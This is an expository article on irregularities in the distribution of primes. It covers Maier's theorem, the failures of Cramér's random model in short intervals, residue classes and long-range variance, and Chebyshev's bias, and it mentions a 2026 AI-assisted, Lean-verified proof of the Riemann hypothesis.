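So ω rises at u if ω(u − 1) is greater than ω(u), and falls if it is smaller. This delay makes ω overshoot and oscillate around a limit. The limit is e^(−γ), about 0.5615, because very long rows contain the share of coprime numbers that Mertens's theorem gives for a complete block, e^(−γ)/log z.

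Dividing the share in the row, ω(λ)/log z, by the share in a complete block gives

e^γ · ω(λ)

This is the factor by which the average row of length z^λ departs from the expected number of primes.

| λ | ω(λ) | e^γ · ω(λ) | Average row, compared with expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.6667 | 1.187 | 19 per cent too many |
| 2 | 0.5000 | 0.891 | 11 per cent too few |
| 2.48 | 0.5615 | 1.000 | As expected |
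| 2.76 | 0.5671 | 1.010 | 1.0 per cent too many |
| 3 | 0.5644 | 1.005 | 0.5 per cent too many |
| 3.47 | 0.5608 | 0.999 | 0.1 per cent too few |

The value at λ = 2 comes from the same 12 per cent error as multiplying 1 − 1/p over all primes up to √x, since 0.891 is 1/1.123. Maier's contribution was to show that the error also affects arbitrarily large numbers. Because rP + j has the same prime factors up to z as j, adding rP to the numbers up to z² produces the same shortage among much larger numbers.

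The oscillation shrinks very fast as u grows. *Primes in almost all short intervals* (2024) bounds ω(u) between 0.5612 and 0.5617 for all u ≥ 4, so the average row stays within 0.05 per cent of expectation. By Weingartner's figures, ω(u) is about 2 × 10^(−7) above its limit at u = 6 and about 4 × 10^(−14) below it at u = 10.

### Both too many and too few for every λ

At λ = 2.76, the average row has too many primes, but by Maier's theorem some intervals of that length also have too few. To find them, we can keep the row length at (log x)^λ but remove the multiples of fewer primes. If z is (log x)^(λ/u) for some u above λ, the row has length z^u, and the factor becomes e^γ · ω(u). We can therefore use the value of ω at any u from λ upwards without changing the interval length.

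Some of these values must lie above e^(−γ) and others below it. The survey *Euler's constant* (2013) records Maier's lemma that ω(u) − e^(−γ) changes sign at least once between a − 1 and a, for every a ≥ 2. Granville notes that Henryk Iwaniec showed that this difference crosses zero once or twice in every interval of length 1. So for every λ, some u gives an excess and another gives a deficit.

Weingartner states a sharper form of the theorem. For infinitely many x, the ratio of the true count to the expected count comes arbitrarily close to the maximum of e^γ · ω(u) over u ≥ λ, or exceeds it. For infinitely many x, the ratio also comes arbitrarily close to the minimum, or falls below it. For λ = 2.5, this gives excesses of about 1 per cent and deficits of about 0.1 per cent. For λ = 3, the excess falls to 0.5 per cent and the deficit stays the same.

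Soundararajan points out another way to reach smaller values of λ. Suppose that an interval of length (log x)^2.7 has 1 per cent too many primes, and we cut it into pieces of length (log x)^2.1. At least one piece must have an excess of 1 per cent or more, because otherwise the excess over the whole interval would be below 1 per cent. An irregularity at one length therefore implies one at least as large at every shorter length.

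### How far out the rows must lie

For a given interval length, the effect is largest when z is as large as possible, but the size of the primorial P limits z. By the prime number theorem, log P is asymptotically equal to z, so P is roughly e^z. The rows start at multiples of P, so x is at least P and z can be at most about log x.

In practice x must be much larger than P, because a column needs many entries for us to count its primes reliably. If x is P^D for a fixed number D, then log x is about Dz. D makes little difference to the result, because (Dz)^λ equals z^u for some u that tends to λ as z grows.

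The standard theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, due to Carl Ludwig Siegel and Arnold Walfisz, was too weak for this purpose because it covers common differences only up to any fixed power of log x, whereas P is a fixed power of x. A theorem of Enrico Bombieri and Askold Vinogradov covers almost all differences up to nearly √x, but Maier needed a result for particular ones.

Maier instead used an estimate by Patrick Gallagher. Its relative error is of order e^(−cD), for some positive constant c, plus a term that vanishes as x grows. If D is large enough, the error is smaller than the irregularity the matrix is meant to detect. For example, if the average row should have 0.5 per cent too many primes, D must be large enough to keep the error in each column well below 0.5 per cent.

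Gallagher's estimate requires that no Dirichlet L-function for the modulus P has a Siegel zero. Dirichlet L-functions are relatives of the zeta function that encode how primes divide among residue classes, and a Siegel zero is a hypothetical zero of such a function at a real number extremely close to 1. If one existed for P, about half of the coprime columns could contain almost no primes and the other half almost twice their share. Maier could not rule this out, but a theorem of Edmund Landau and Arnold Page shows that moduli with such zeros are rare, so he could choose infinitely many values of z whose primorials are not among them.

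The generalised Riemann hypothesis places all the relevant zeros of Dirichlet L-functions on a single line, far from 1. Granville notes that if it holds, R = P² is enough and Maier's proof needs no special choice of P. Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI system Claude, on 20 November 2026. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four machine checks of the Lean proof finished without errors. Maier's argument therefore now works for every large z, with no need to avoid Siegel zeros.

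### A proof with the tools of the 1930s

Pintz found a proof that does not need Gallagher's estimate. He makes the matrix much taller, so that P is far smaller than x. He takes z to be about (log x)^(1/N), where N can be any fixed number above 2. Then P is about e^((log x)^(1/N)), which is smaller than e^(c√(log x)) for any fixed positive c once x is large. For common differences of that size, a classical formula for primes in progressions already gives the equal shares, again provided there is no Siegel zero.

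A row of length (log x)^λ now has length z^(λN), so the average row contains e^γ · ω(λN) times the expected number of primes. This factor is above 1 for some N and below 1 for others, so both an excess and a deficit still occur. The proof is easier, but it gives much smaller irregularities. For λ = 3, λN must be above 6, and just above 6 the excess is about one part in three million, compared with one part in 200 for Maier's choice of z.

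Pintz also found a way around Siegel zeros that does not restrict z. If P has such a zero, he removes from P the largest prime factor, p₀, of the modulus from which the zero comes. The new product no longer has that zero, and a second one as close to 1 cannot occur. Pintz shows that p₀ cannot be small, so removing it hardly changes the number of coprime columns. With this change, he finds irregular intervals between N and 3N for every sufficiently large N, whereas Maier's original argument would place them only somewhere between N and e^(c√N).

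Pintz concludes that mathematicians could have found the irregularities much earlier. The formula for primes in progressions and Landau's result on the rarity of Siegel zeros were known by 1918, and Buchstab published his theorem a year after Cramér's paper. Mathematicians would still have had to correct the model for small primes, notice that numbers without small factors are irregular in short intervals, and average over many such intervals to carry the result over to the primes. The first step would have been natural in 1936, since everyone knew that half the members of the random set are even.

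### Why almost all intervals still behave

Selberg's theorem of 1943 seems at first to conflict with Maier's, because it shows that almost all intervals of length (log x)^λ contain the expected number of primes when λ is above 2. Selberg proved this by bounding the average squared error. If each prime p has weight log p, the expected total for an interval of length h is h. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, the squared error, averaged over starting points up to N, is at most a constant times h(log N)².

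Now suppose that a share s of the intervals have an error larger than εh. They alone contribute at least sε²h² to the average, so s is at most a constant times

(log N)² / (ε²h)

If h is (log N)^λ, this bound is (log N)^(2−λ)/ε², which tends to zero for any λ above 2. With λ = 3, for example, the share of bad starting points falls at least as fast as 1/log N.

Selberg's theorem no longer has to assume the Riemann hypothesis, because *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis on 21 November 2026. The theorem permits exceptions as long as they become rare, and Maier's intervals are rare enough. With R = P², the rows start at multiples of a number about as large as the cube root of x.

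The exceptions are still numerous. Granville gives a lower bound of x/e^((log x)^c) for the number of irregular starting points up to x, where c is below 1 and depends on λ, and this bound eventually exceeds x^0.99. As a share of all starting points, however, the bound is e^(−(log x)^c), which tends to zero faster than any fixed power of 1/log x, so Maier's theorem is compatible with Selberg's.

The rarity also explains where the old argument for the model went wrong. The argument was that small primes have the same effect everywhere. This is true of each prime p separately, because an interval of length h contains h/p multiples of p, give or take less than one. But with z near log x, there are about z/log z primes, along with all their products, and each adds a small rounding error. At most starting points, these errors largely cancel. Just after a multiple of P, however, the multiples of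 every prime up to z line up as they do after zero, and the errors add up to a fixed percentage of the count.

For typical intervals, the model's prediction may hold at even shorter lengths. Montgomery and Soundararajan (2004), in *Primes in Short Intervals*, give evidence that the weighted count of primes in an interval of length h is approximately normally distributed, with mean h and variance h log(N/h). The model gives a variance of h log N, which is nearly the same when h = (log N)^λ. If their formula for the variance is right, almost all such intervals contain close to the expected number of primes for every λ above 1.

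Granville thinks it plausible that every interval contains the expected number of primes once its length grows faster than every fixed power of log x, but nobody has proved it.

### Why computation had not shown it

Irregularities of 1 per cent are hard to find in tables of primes because ordinary random variation conceals them. In the earlier example with λ = 3 near 10^20, an interval of about 97,700 numbers should contain 2,121 primes, with a standard deviation of 46. Montgomery and Soundararajan's formula lowers the standard deviation to about 40, which is still much larger than Maier's effect of 0.5 per cent, or about 11 primes.

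Starting at a multiple of a large primorial would not have helped much. The largest primorial below 10^20 is the product of the primes up to 53, about 3.26 × 10^19, and it has only three multiples in that range. Since 97,700 is about 53^2.89, the limiting formula would give an excess of about 0.85 per cent, or 18 primes, in each row, which is less than half a standard deviation.

The limiting formula is also misleading for numbers of this size. At λ = 2, it gives a deficit of 11 per cent, because the number of primes up to z² is asymptotically z²/log(z²), but the actual number is noticeably larger when z is small. The table compares the count of numbers up to z² that are coprime to the primorial of z with the count expected from their share in a complete block.

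| z | Digits in the primorial | Coprime numbers up to z² | Expected from a complete block | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 1,205 | 1,203 | 0.2 per cent too many |
| 1,000 | 416 | 78,331 | about 81,000 | 3 per cent too few |
| 10,000 | about 4,300 | 5,760,227 | about 6.09 million | 5 per cent too few |

For z = 100, where the rows lie among numbers with at least 37 digits, the deficit has not yet appeared. For numbers with 4,300 digits, it has reached only half its limiting size.

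Longer intervals reduce the random variation only slowly. In a single interval with λ = 3, an excess of 0.5 per cent equals three standard deviations when the expected count is about 330,000. Then log x is about 577, and x has about 250 digits.

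## How widespread is the irregularity Maier found?

Maier's theorem covers intervals whose length is a fixed power of log x. Hildebrand and Maier (1989), in *Irregularities in the distribution of primes in short intervals*, extended it to much longer intervals. Researchers later found the same effect in residue classes, in prime pairs and in many sets unrelated to primes.

### Longer intervals

For intervals whose length grows faster than any fixed power of log x, the percentage error in the predicted number of primes may tend to zero. The Cramér model also makes the stronger prediction that the count in an interval of length h is off by little more than √h.

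Consider intervals near x of length h = e^((log x)^τ), where τ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This length eventually exceeds every fixed power of log x but stays below every fixed power of x. If each prime p has weight log p, the expected total weight in an interval is h. For τ below 1/3, Hildebrand and Maier found intervals where the total exceeds h, and others where it falls short, by about h^(1 − τ/(1−τ)) or more. When τ is 1/4 this is h^(2/3), far above the deviation of roughly √h that the Cramér model predicts. At τ = 1/3 the exponent drops to 1/2, and the result no longer contradicts the model.

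Under the generalised Riemann hypothesis, the exponent can be improved to 1 − τ, which contradicts the model for every τ below 1/2. Granville and Soundararajan later proved this without the hypothesis in *An uncertainty principle for arithmetic sequences*.

The exponent comes from sieving. If we remove the multiples of all primes up to z, the share of numbers left in an interval of length h = z^u can differ from the average by a fraction of about u^(−u). When z is near log x, u is about (log x)^τ/log log x, so u log u is about τ(log x)^τ, or τ log h. The fraction is therefore about h^(−τ), and the error in the total is about h^(1−τ).

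Soundararajan suggests that the square-root prediction may hold for every interval once h exceeds e^((log x)^(1/2+δ)), for any fixed δ above 0. He considers this safe to conjecture when h is at least a fixed power of x.

### Primes in residue classes

Primes should also spread evenly over the residue classes coprime to a number q. With the same weights, the expected total up to x in each of these φ(q) classes is x/φ(q). If q is close to x, each class contains few integers up to x, much as a short interval does.

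The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem bounds the sum, over all q up to Q, of the largest error among the residue classes mod q. For any fixed A, this sum is at most a constant times x/(log x)^A when Q is √x/(log x)^B, for some B that depends on A. The Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, in the form given in *The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem (statement)*, extends this to Q = x^(1−ε) for any fixed ε above 0. A stronger form extended it to Q = x/(log x)^B, as a version of the Cramér model for residue classes would suggest.

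John Friedlander and Andrew Granville refuted the stronger form in *Limitations to the equi-distribution of primes* (1989). They showed that, however large B is, the errors for q between Q and 2Q sometimes add up to at least a fixed fraction of x. The usual form, with x^(1−ε), remains open and is strong enough for work on bounded gaps between primes.

Their proof changes Maier's matrix so that row r contains the numbers rP + jq for j = 1, 2, 3, ..., where q and P are coprime. Each row now lies in a single residue class modulo q. A prime factor of P divides rP + jq exactly when it divides j, so the same columns as before contain no primes. For example, if P = 210 and q = 11, only one of the first ten numbers in each row is coprime to 210, while four of the next ten are. The columns are still progressions with common difference P, so the rest of Maier's argument still works. The proof applies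 to any q without too many small prime factors, since P has to leave those out.

In this construction the residue class changes from row to row, so the primes in one fixed class might still have been distributed regularly. Granville describes a second matrix that rules this out, with entries 1 + j(rP − 1). Every number in row r leaves remainder 1 on division by rP − 1. Each entry also equals jrP − (j − 1), which shares a factor with P exactly when j − 1 does, so some columns again contain no primes.

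Exceptions are rare, as they are for intervals. Among all coprime residue classes modulo q, with q up to x/(log x)^B, the share whose prime count is off by at least a fixed percentage is at most of order 1/(log x)^B.

The Hardy–Littlewood formula has the same weakness in short intervals. Granville notes that for any fixed B and large enough x, there is some even distance up to 2 log x for which the interval from x to x + (log x)^B contains more prime pairs that far apart than the formula predicts, by a fixed percentage. The singular series corrects for the distance between the two primes, but not for where the interval starts.

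### Any set shaped by sieving

In 2000, Balog and Wooley found Maier's effect, which had seemed unique to primes, among the sums of two squares, such as 13 = 4 + 9. Granville and Soundararajan then proved a general theorem about the effect.

For a set of whole numbers, let A(x) be the number of members that are at most x. Suppose the share of members divisible by d is about g(d)/d, where g(de) = g(d)g(e) whenever d and e are coprime. For the set of all whole numbers, g(p) is 1 for every prime p. For the set of primes, g(p) is 0. For the sums of two squares, g(p) is 1 if p leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and 1/p if it leaves remainder 3.

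The theorem requires that g never exceeds 1 and that, for some fixed α above 0,

Σ (1 − g(p)) · (log p)/p ≥ α log log x

where the sum runs over the primes below log x. The left side measures how strongly small primes shape the set. It is zero for the set of all whole numbers, so the theorem does not apply to them. For the primes, α can be close to 1, and for the sums of two squares close to 1/2.

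The function g also determines s(q, a), the share of the set expected in residue class a mod q. For the primes, this share is 1/φ(q) if a is coprime to q and 0 otherwise. The theorem states that for every large enough fixed u there is a positive c, depending only on α and u, such that for all large x at least one of two things happens.

- Some interval from v to v + h, lying between x/4 and x and with h at least (log x)^u, satisfies |A(v + h) − A(v) − h·A(x)/x| ≥ c · h·A(x)/x.
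- For some q smaller than any fixed power of x, some class a and some y between x/4 and x, the number A(y; q, a) of members up to y in that class satisfies |A(y; q, a) − s(q, a)·y·A(x)/x| ≥ c · A(x)/φ(q).

In words, the set is uneven either in short intervals or in residue classes for fairly small q.

Suppose a set is evenly distributed in both short intervals and arithmetic progressions. We can count its members in a matrix whose rows are intervals of length h and whose columns are progressions with common difference q. If every row holds its expected number and each column a holds its expected share s(q, a), the two totals agree only if s(q, 1), ..., s(q, h) add up to about h/q. The shares of a complete block of q columns add up to 1. But when q is a product of many small primes and h is far smaller than q, the first h columns are unrepresentative, and for suitable h their shares add up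 to too much or too little. The set must therefore be uneven in its rows or in its columns. For the primes, the prime number theorem for arithmetic progressions rules out uneven columns, so the unevenness must be in the short intervals.

Other sets can be uneven in residue classes instead of short intervals. Granville and Soundararajan start with the numbers up to a primorial q that are coprime to it, and cut them into blocks of length about (log q)^4. Wherever a block's count differs from the expected count by more than (log q)^3, they replace its members with an arbitrary selection of the expected size. These replacements change only a few members but make the set even in short intervals, so by the theorem it must now be uneven in residue classes.

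The theorem guarantees only a minute irregularity. For the primes, it requires u to be at least 50,000, and c is then of order e^(−158,000,000). Arguments designed for the primes, such as Maier's, give a far larger irregularity.

The irregularity comes from sieving. With probability one, a random subset of all the whole numbers does not have it. But every subset of the primes whose overall density is steady, including a random subset, is irregular in residue classes modulo some q up to x/(log x)^u. Even light sieving is enough. The numbers n with no prime factor between (log n)^0.9 and log n make up 90 per cent of all whole numbers, yet the same result holds for their subsets. The Cramér model misses the effect because it draws its members from all the whole numbers.

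### The fullest and emptiest intervals

Granville and Lumley studied how far the number of primes in a short interval can stray from its expected value. They looked at the largest and smallest counts among intervals of length h that start between x and 2x. There are about x such intervals, so the most extreme count should have probability about 1/x.

Write h as T(log x)^2, so that the expected count is T log x. Under the Poisson law, a count of u log x has probability of about x^(−(u log(u/T) − u + T)). Setting this equal to 1/x gives

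u log(u/T) − u + T = 1

The solution above T gives the fullest interval, and the solution below T gives the emptiest. If T is at most 1, the emptiest interval has no primes. The table lists the solutions before any correction for small primes.

| Interval length, as a multiple of (log x)^2 | Fullest interval, compared with the average | Emptiest interval, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
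| 0.1 | 8.2 times | no primes |
| 0.5 | 3.6 times | no primes |
| 1 | 2.7 times | no primes |
| 2 | 2.2 times | 0.19 times |
| 10 | 1.5 times | 0.59 times |
| 100 | 1.14 times | 0.86 times |

When T is small, u is about 1/log(1/T), so the largest count is about log x/log((log x)^2/h). As the interval length h grows from log x to (log x)^2, the average count grows by a factor of log x, but the largest count grows only by a factor of order log log x. Granville and Lumley had not seen this slow growth noted before.

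For intervals shorter than log x, they expect the largest count to equal the size of the largest pattern that fits in the interval and has a non-zero singular series. Their data for x from 10^9 to 10^12 agree exactly with this up to a length of about 1.5 log x, though they expect the agreement beyond log x to fail for larger x. Between log x and ½(log x)^2 the formula is fairly close, but its curve bends upwards while the data bend downwards, and they have no explanation for this. Around (log x)^2, the predicted largest count is about 35 per cent too high. They attribute this to the small size of x, which is plausible but hard to check.

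In intervals longer than (log x)^2, random variation fades and the effect of small primes remains. Granville and Lumley conjecture that for λ above 2, the largest and smallest counts of primes in intervals of length (log x)^λ near x are σ₊(λ) and σ₋(λ) times the expected number. These constants come from sieving alone. When the multiples of all primes up to z are removed from an interval of length z^λ, the number of integers left depends on where the interval starts. σ₊(λ) and σ₋(λ) are the largest and smallest limits, as z grows, of the ratio of that number to its average.

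Maier's intervals show that σ₊(2) is at least 1.01 and σ₋(2) is at most 0.891. General sieve bounds allow σ₊(2) to be as large as 1.78 and σ₋(2) to be as small as 0. Granville showed that the constants would reach the sieve bounds if there were infinitely many Siegel zeros, which the generalised Riemann hypothesis rules out.

Maier's starting points are not the most extreme for λ below about 1.5, and nobody knows whether they are for λ above 2. Maier and Stewart (2007), in *On intervals with few prime numbers*, found emptier intervals by first removing multiples of the larger primes, then removing, for each small prime, the residue class containing the most remaining numbers. For λ = 1.25, this gives intervals with about 35 per cent too few primes, compared with 11 per cent from Maier's construction.

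### Where the Poisson law stops

Gallagher derived the Poisson law for intervals of length c log x with c fixed. In *The Poisson tail conjecture for primes in short intervals*, Jha (2026) studies the case where c grows with x, assuming a form of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture that holds uniformly for large patterns.

The answer depends on L = √(log log x · log log log x). The quantity e^L grows faster than any fixed power of log log x but more slowly than any fixed power of log x. Jha proves that the share of empty intervals stays asymptotically equal to e^(−c) for c up to e^(L/√7). Once c exceeds roughly e^(√2·L), the share is larger than e^(−c) by a factor that grows without limit. The exact point of change between these two values of c is unknown. At x = 10^100 they would be about 3 and 73, though the theorems apply only when x is sufficiently large.

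The excess comes from rare starting points where small primes remove unusually many numbers. With probability about e^(−w), a random starting point has the remainders modulo the primes up to w that remove the most candidates. An estimate by Hildebrand and Maier shows that these remainders lower the number of remaining candidates by a fraction δ of about u^(−u), where u = log h/log w, so the interval is empty with probability about e^(−(1−δ)c) instead of e^(−c). The product of the two probabilities, e^(−c + δc − w), exceeds e^(−c) once c is greater than w/δ. The logarithm of w/δ is about log w + L²/(2 log w), and its smallest possible value is √2·L.

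The error is worse when c = (log x)^δ for a fixed δ between 0 and 1. The share of empty intervals is then at least about e^(−κc), for some fixed κ below 1, while in the random set the share of gaps longer than c log x stays close to e^(−c) whenever c grows more slowly than log x. So if the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture holds in this strong form, Maier's effect contradicts the model even for intervals shorter than (log x)^2, where his own theorem does not contradict it.

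These failures concern very rare intervals. Across typical intervals, the distribution of prime counts gradually changes from Poisson to normal as the expected count grows. Montgomery and Soundararajan predict a normal distribution for intervals with starting points up to N and length h between (log N)^(1+δ) and N^(1−δ), for any small fixed δ. At h = √N, the Cramér model's variance is twice what they predict for the primes.

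## Why are primes steadier than coin flips over long ranges?

Over long ranges, the primes stray much less from their expected count than independent random choices would. In the Cramér model, the count up to x = 10^18 typically differs from Li(x) by about 155 million. The true count is 24,739,954,287,740,860, only 21.9 million below Li(x).

A single small error is weak evidence against the model, which gives an error of 21.9 million or less at 10^18 a probability of about 11 per cent. But the errors are small at every size. If someone tossed a coin a million times, repeated this many times, and always got within 70 of half a million heads, we would stop believing that the coin was fair.

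| x | Typical error in the Cramér model, √(x/log x) | √x/log x | Li(x) minus the true count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 2,330 | 543 | 753 |
| 10^12 | 190,000 | 36,200 | 38,262 |
| 10^16 | 16.5 million | 2.7 million | 3.2 million |
| 10^18 | 155 million | 24.1 million | 21.9 million |
| 10^20 | 1.47 billion | 217 million | 223 million |

The true errors stay close to √x/log x, which is smaller than the model's typical error by a factor of √(log x), and that factor grows without limit. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function explain the difference.

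### The Riemann hypothesis and its proof

For s above 1, the zeta function is the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ... . Leonhard Euler showed that it also equals the product of 1/(1 − p^(−s)) over all primes p. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers s and linked the error in estimates of the number of primes to the values of s where the function is zero. Apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero has the form β + iγ, with β between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that β is always 1/2.

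A zero with real part β produces errors close to x^β for some arbitrarily large x. For every zero with real part β there is another with real part 1 − β, so the errors are smallest when every β is 1/2. The hypothesis therefore means that Li(x) is about as accurate as it could possibly be. Lowell Schoenfeld put this in an explicit form in 1976:

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · log x / (8π) for every x ≥ 2657

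Here li(x) is Li(x) plus about 1.05. At 10^18 the bound is 1.65 billion, well above the Cramér model's 155 million, so the hypothesis in this form does not contradict the model. The contradiction appears only in the average error.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it after dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matches the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. The certificate covers only the zeta function, but the proof also establishes the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, and Andrew Sutherland, at MIT, checked both results.

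On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed the checks at both universities. 听雨 (2026) reports in *黎曼猜想证明通过独立验证* that Sutherland then used it to derive Schoenfeld's bound in Lean. He had already verified in Lean that the bound is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof for human readers. By 22 November, the guide had reached 265 pages but still lacked a proof of the main inequality.

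Cramér's theorem of 1920 and many later results assumed the Riemann hypothesis. They now hold without that condition.

### The error as a sum of waves

The formula that connects primes to zeros is simplest for a weighted count. Give each prime power p^k the weight log p, and let ψ(x) be the total weight up to x. The squares and higher powers are rare, so ψ(x) is close to the total weight of the primes alone, and the prime number theorem makes it asymptotically equal to x. The explicit formula gives the error:

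ψ(x) − x = −Σ x^ρ/ρ + (terms of order log x at most)

The sum runs over all the nontrivial zeros ρ. These come in pairs, 1/2 + iγ and 1/2 − iγ, and each pair adds one wave to the error. The wave has a height of 2√x/|ρ| and completes a cycle each time log x increases by 2π/γ. For the lowest pair, γ is about 14.13, so the wave has a height of about 0.14√x and completes a cycle whenever x grows by 56 per cent. Higher zeros give smaller and faster waves.

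Cramér used this formula in 1920 to find the average size of the squared error. Brent outlines the argument. Squaring the sum produces a term for every pair of waves. Two waves with different frequencies drift in and out of step, so their product largely cancels when we average over x. For zeros at heights γ and γ′, the average up to X is at most of order

X / (γγ′(1 + |γ − γ′|))

We still need to show that these terms, without the factor X, have a finite sum. The nth zero has height about 2πn/log n, so pairing it with itself gives a term of order (log n)²/n². About log n other zeros lie within a distance of 1, and pairing it with them adds a total of order (log n)³/n². The sum of (log n)³/n² over all n is finite, and a similar estimate covers zeros that are further apart. The average of (ψ(x) − x)² up to X is therefore at most a constant times X.

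Removing the prime squares and higher powers changes the weighted total by about √x, so the same bound holds for the primes alone. Dividing out the weights, which are close to log x for most primes, gives Cramér's theorem for the ordinary count of primes, which bounds the mean square of π(x) − Li(x) by a constant times x/(log x)².

In the Cramér model, the variance of the number of primes up to x is about x/log x. If each prime n is weighted by log n, each number n contributes about log n − 1 to the variance, for a total of about x(log x − 2). Brent compared this with the true weighted error of the primes at each power of ten from 100 to 10^8. The squared error divided by x stayed between 0.99 and 2.65, while the model's variance divided by x rises from 2.6 to 16.4.

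Pintz noticed this contradiction a few years after Maier's theorem but did not publish it until 2007. The model also fails if the Riemann hypothesis is false, because a zero with real part β above 1/2 would give errors close to x^β, much larger than √x, so the model is wrong either way. Cramér published his theorem 16 years before his paper on the model, and Brent says it is unclear whether he ever noticed the conflict.

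### Why removing small primes does not help

Granville's model, which leaves out the multiples of small primes, has the same irregularities in short intervals as the primes. Pintz proved that no change of this kind can correct the model's long-range error as long as each number is still chosen independently.

He considers any model that starts with a set of candidates between x/2 and x, including all the primes there. It then chooses each candidate independently, with a probability raised by a factor A to make up for the numbers it left out. If the range contains N whole numbers, there are N/A candidates, each chosen with probability about A/log x. The variance of the count is about

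(N/log x) · (1 − A/log x)

For this to fall to the true order, x/(log x)², A must differ from log x by at most a constant. Each candidate is then chosen with probability close to 1, so almost nothing in the model is random, and the candidates are the primes plus at most about x/(log x)² other numbers.

At 10^18, removing the multiples of all primes up to 1,000 reduces the model's typical error only from 155 million to about 130 million. Removing the multiples of all primes up to a million reduces it to about 100 million. To reach 25 million, we would have to remove the multiples of every prime up to roughly 760 million, and by then more than 97 per cent of the remaining candidates would be primes.

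This failure is tiny relative to the count, since even 155 million is less than one part in 100 million of the primes up to 10^18. In Maier's intervals, the model is off by a fixed percentage. But those intervals are very rare, whereas the long-range fluctuations the model predicts are too large on average over all x. To get these fluctuations right, a model must make choices that depend on one another, so that a surplus of primes in one place makes a deficit elsewhere more likely.

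### Intervals of intermediate length

The same effect appears gradually as intervals get longer. For an interval of length H near x, with each prime p again given the weight log p, the Cramér model's variance is H log x, while Montgomery and Soundararajan conjecture that the primes' variance is H log(x/H). At x = 10^18, the variance should therefore be two-thirds of the model's for an interval of a million numbers, and a third for an interval of 10^12 numbers.

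The waves explain the formula, because the error in an interval is the change in the total error between its two ends. A wave from a zero at a height well below x/H changes by about H/√x over the interval, whatever the height. Waves from much higher zeros are too small to matter. There are about (x/2πH) log(x/H) zeros up to height x/H, and each contributes about H²/x to the variance, so the total is of order H log(x/H). The exact sum gives H log(x/H) itself, provided that the products of different waves cancel on average.

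Whether they cancel depends on how the zeros are spaced. Daniel Goldston and Hugh Montgomery showed in 1987 that, given the Riemann hypothesis, the variance formula is equivalent to a strong form of Montgomery's pair correlation conjecture, which describes the spacing and is still open.

The formula also implies that a surplus of primes in one interval makes a deficit in the next slightly more likely, whereas successive coin tosses are independent. Two neighbouring intervals of length H form one of length 2H, with variance 2H log(x/2H). This is 2H log 2 less than the sum of their separate variances, so the errors in their prime counts must have a correlation of about −log 2/log(x/H), which is −0.05 for intervals of 10^12 numbers near 10^18.

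Mathematicians have proved only a weaker result. Soundararajan outlines an argument, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the variance is at most a constant times H(1 + log(x/H))². This bound is below the model's H log x only when H is a fairly large share of x. At x = 10^18, ignoring the constant, H must be more than about x/230.

There is good numerical evidence for shorter intervals. Brent divided ten million consecutive numbers into 1,000 blocks of 10,000 and compared the number of primes in each block with the sum of 1/log n over that block. His chi-squared statistic adds up the squared errors, each divided by the expected count. For the numbers starting at 10^10, independent random errors would give a fit at least as close with probability only 8.7 × 10^(−31). Probabilities like this can be used to work out the ratio of the variance of the counts to the expected count.

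| Blocks start at | Cramér model | From H log(x/H) | Brent's counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^7 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 10^8 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 10^9 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 10^10 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The figures for 1,000 blocks have a sampling error of about 0.02, which is too small to explain how far they are from the model's prediction. The conjectured formula is close, though it leaves out smaller terms that matter more at the start of the table.

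Brent ran the same test on twin primes. Their counts were also steadier than independent choices would make them, but much less so than the counts of primes. For the numbers from 10^10, independent choices would give twin-prime counts this steady with probability 1.3 × 10^(−4). The error in the total count of twin primes drifts slowly, like the running score in a coin-tossing game, while the error for primes swings rapidly. Brent's explanation is that the zeta zeros constrain the primes, and nothing similar seems to constrain twin primes.

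### Chebyshev's bias

Every prime above 2 leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4. The two classes contain asymptotically equal numbers of primes, but in 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that the remainder 3 class usually has more. Up to 100, there are 13 primes with remainder 3 and 11 with remainder 1. In 1957, John Leech found that primes with remainder 1 first outnumber those with remainder 3 at 26,861.

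The bias comes from the squares of primes. The square of any odd number leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, so the squares of all odd primes (9, 25, 49 and so on) fall in that class. The explicit formula for remainder classes balances the two classes by counting prime powers as well as primes. In the unweighted form of the count, each prime square counts as half a prime. The squares make up part of the total for remainder 1, so that class has fewer primes than the other, by about half the number of primes up to √x, or about √x/log x.

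The actual lead is this offset plus waves, which now come from the zeros of a Dirichlet L-function. The waves are also of order √x/log x, so the offset never becomes negligible beside them. If we chose odd numbers independently, the lead would fluctuate by about √(x/log x). At 10^18 that is more than six times the offset, and the bias would be very hard to see. Chebyshev could spot it in a table only because the primes fluctuate much less than independent choices would.

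Remainder 3 leads at x when more primes up to x leave remainder 3 on division by 4 than leave remainder 1. The share of numbers up to x at which it leads does not converge as x grows, so Rubinstein and Sarnak (1994), in *Chebyshev's Bias*, used logarithmic density, which gives every doubling of x equal weight. They found that, by this measure, remainder 3 leads 99.59 per cent of the time.

The result needed two assumptions. One was the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which Alpöge has now proved. This hypothesis alone implies that the lead, divided by √x/log x, has a limiting distribution, and that remainder 1 is ahead for a positive share of the time. It does not show that the exact share exists.

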